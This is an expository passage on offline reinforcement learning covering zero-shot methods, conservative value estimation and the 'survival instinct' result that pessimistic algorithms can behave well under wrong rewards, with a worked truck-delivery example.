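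SAM's advantage is that Juba and Stern's theorem covers many goals by averaging over a distribution of problems. The standard theorems for MOReL and MOPO cover one reward at a time. CQL is less reusable than either, because its penalty acts on Q-values that already contain the reward. A new goal therefore requires retraining on the logged data.

Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning try to remove this retraining. The learner trains once on a log and must then act well on a new task without practice. One approach, forward-backward representations, trains two networks whose combined outputs predict how much discounted time a policy will spend in each state. Multiplying each state's time by its reward and summing over the states gives the policy's value. The truck's road plan, for example, reaches B on its second action and C on its third, so these states have weights of 0.9 and 0.81.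 The plan's value is 8.1 if there is a reward of 10 at C, and 9 if the reward is at B instead, with no further learning about the roads.

Jeen found that such methods overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, for every task at once. In a simulated maze, predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and poorer, even though the policies earned low returns. Jeen's remedy extends CQL's idea by lowering the values of missing actions for all tasks.

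In one test, Jeen removed all leftward actions from a maze dataset and asked for a separate policy for each of two goals. After a million learning steps, the ordinary method reached neither goal and the conservative version reached both. On a larger benchmark, the conservative versions did better across the whole range of scores, and their lead grew as the dataset shrank.

Jeen's results partly answer Juba and Stern's question about transfer. Pessimism can protect many goals at once, and it seems to matter most when data are scarce. But Jeen's evidence is empirical, while Juba and Stern asked for a guarantee. In Jeen's experiments, no method, conservative or not, consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 additional training steps in the environment.

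### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The lower-bound argument applies only to the reward the learner receives. If that reward is wrong, a high guaranteed value doesn't show that the policy does what the user wanted. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic methods can behave well even when the reward is wrong.

Researchers trained ATAC, a provably pessimistic offline algorithm, on Hopper data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and better than behaviour cloning. A few even beat policies trained on the true reward. The policies also kept the robot from falling for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

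MOPO's formula suggests why. If every reward is zero, a policy's score is $-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, so the highest-scoring policy is the one with the least estimated model error. That policy stays where the log has data, and it performs well if staying there is good.

The truck example illustrates the effect with MOReL, an ideal detector and $\kappa = 10$. All rewards are zero, and a delivery at C ends the episode. The road plan uses only logged actions until the episode ends, so it scores 0. Sending the empty truck over the bridge scores $-81$, because it leaves the truck at C, where every further action is unknown. Driving the loaded truck onto the bridge also scores $-81$. MOReL therefore delivers the package even though delivery earns no reward. If delivery earned $-10$, the road plan would score $-8.1$ and still score highest. Behaviour cloning would send half of the trucks over the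 bridge empty, as in the log.

The effect depends on how the log was recorded. If the log also marked the empty truck's arrival at C as the end of an episode, both routes would score 0, and MOReL's objective would not favor making the delivery.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the given reward among the policies that stay within the data. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, among others, and assumes that the data include the states and actions of the best policy. The algorithm then behaves well if the data have a positive bias, meaning that every policy that maximizes the given reward under this constraint also does well under the true reward.

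In offline datasets, longer trajectories often have higher returns because people stop recording when things go wrong. In Hopper, for example, a trajectory ends when the robot falls, so a pessimistic learner that avoids running out of data learns not to fall.

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and the failures fit this explanation. In the HalfCheetah datasets, every trajectory has the same length, so length doesn't indicate quality. Algorithms trained on these datasets with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the logged behaviour or behaviour cloning. On Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, the algorithms also did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones, because an agent can stay within such data in many ways, some of them poor. With data from a nearly optimal policy, they usually did well with any reward, because imitation is then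 enough.

The experiments didn't include MOPO or MOReL. CQL was less robust than ATAC. Li and colleagues report that CQL with wrong rewards "almost fails completely" on all the Walker2d datasets, but they also report that every algorithm reached expert level on Walker2d's expert data, so the first statement presumably leaves out the expert data.

These results make benchmark comparisons between methods harder to interpret, because a high score on Hopper may come from a bias in the data rather than from maximizing reward well. To measure the bias, Li and colleagues train an algorithm with each of the three wrong rewards, take the lowest true return $J_{\min}$ among the three resulting policies, and compute $J^*/(J^* - J_{\min})$, where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If the best return is 100, the bias is 5 when the worst policy earns 80 and about 1.1 when it earns 10. Two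 of the 15 locomotion datasets had an infinite bias, because even the worst policy matched the estimated optimum.

This may partly explain why MOReL led on Hopper and lost on HalfCheetah in the 2020 comparisons. It can't be the whole explanation, because one of MOReL's largest leads over CQL, 93.6 to 48.6, came on Hopper data from many policies, where the bias is weaker.

Staying near the data can also serve as a safety measure. Li and colleagues took a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, deleted every transition that had a safety cost, and ran ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, unchanged on the rest. The policies performed about as well as the best specialized method for each task and mostly incurred low costs, except on one group of tasks where the specialized methods also struggled. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. As in SAM, which relies on successful actions,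 the learner gets no bad examples and avoids whatever the examples don't support. But the approach works only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data.

Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. For example, if an operator always avoided a good bridge, a pessimistic learner would avoid it too.

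The data provide no such help to a SAM planner when its goal is wrong. The learned preconditions determine which actions it may use, but only the goal determines which it chooses. Given the wrong goal, it returns a valid plan for that goal, and given an empty goal, it returns an empty plan. More varied logs can only loosen SAM's false restrictions, so they never make its plans less safe. They can, however, worsen the policy of a pessimistic learner with a poor reward, because they add ways to stay within the data without doing anything useful.
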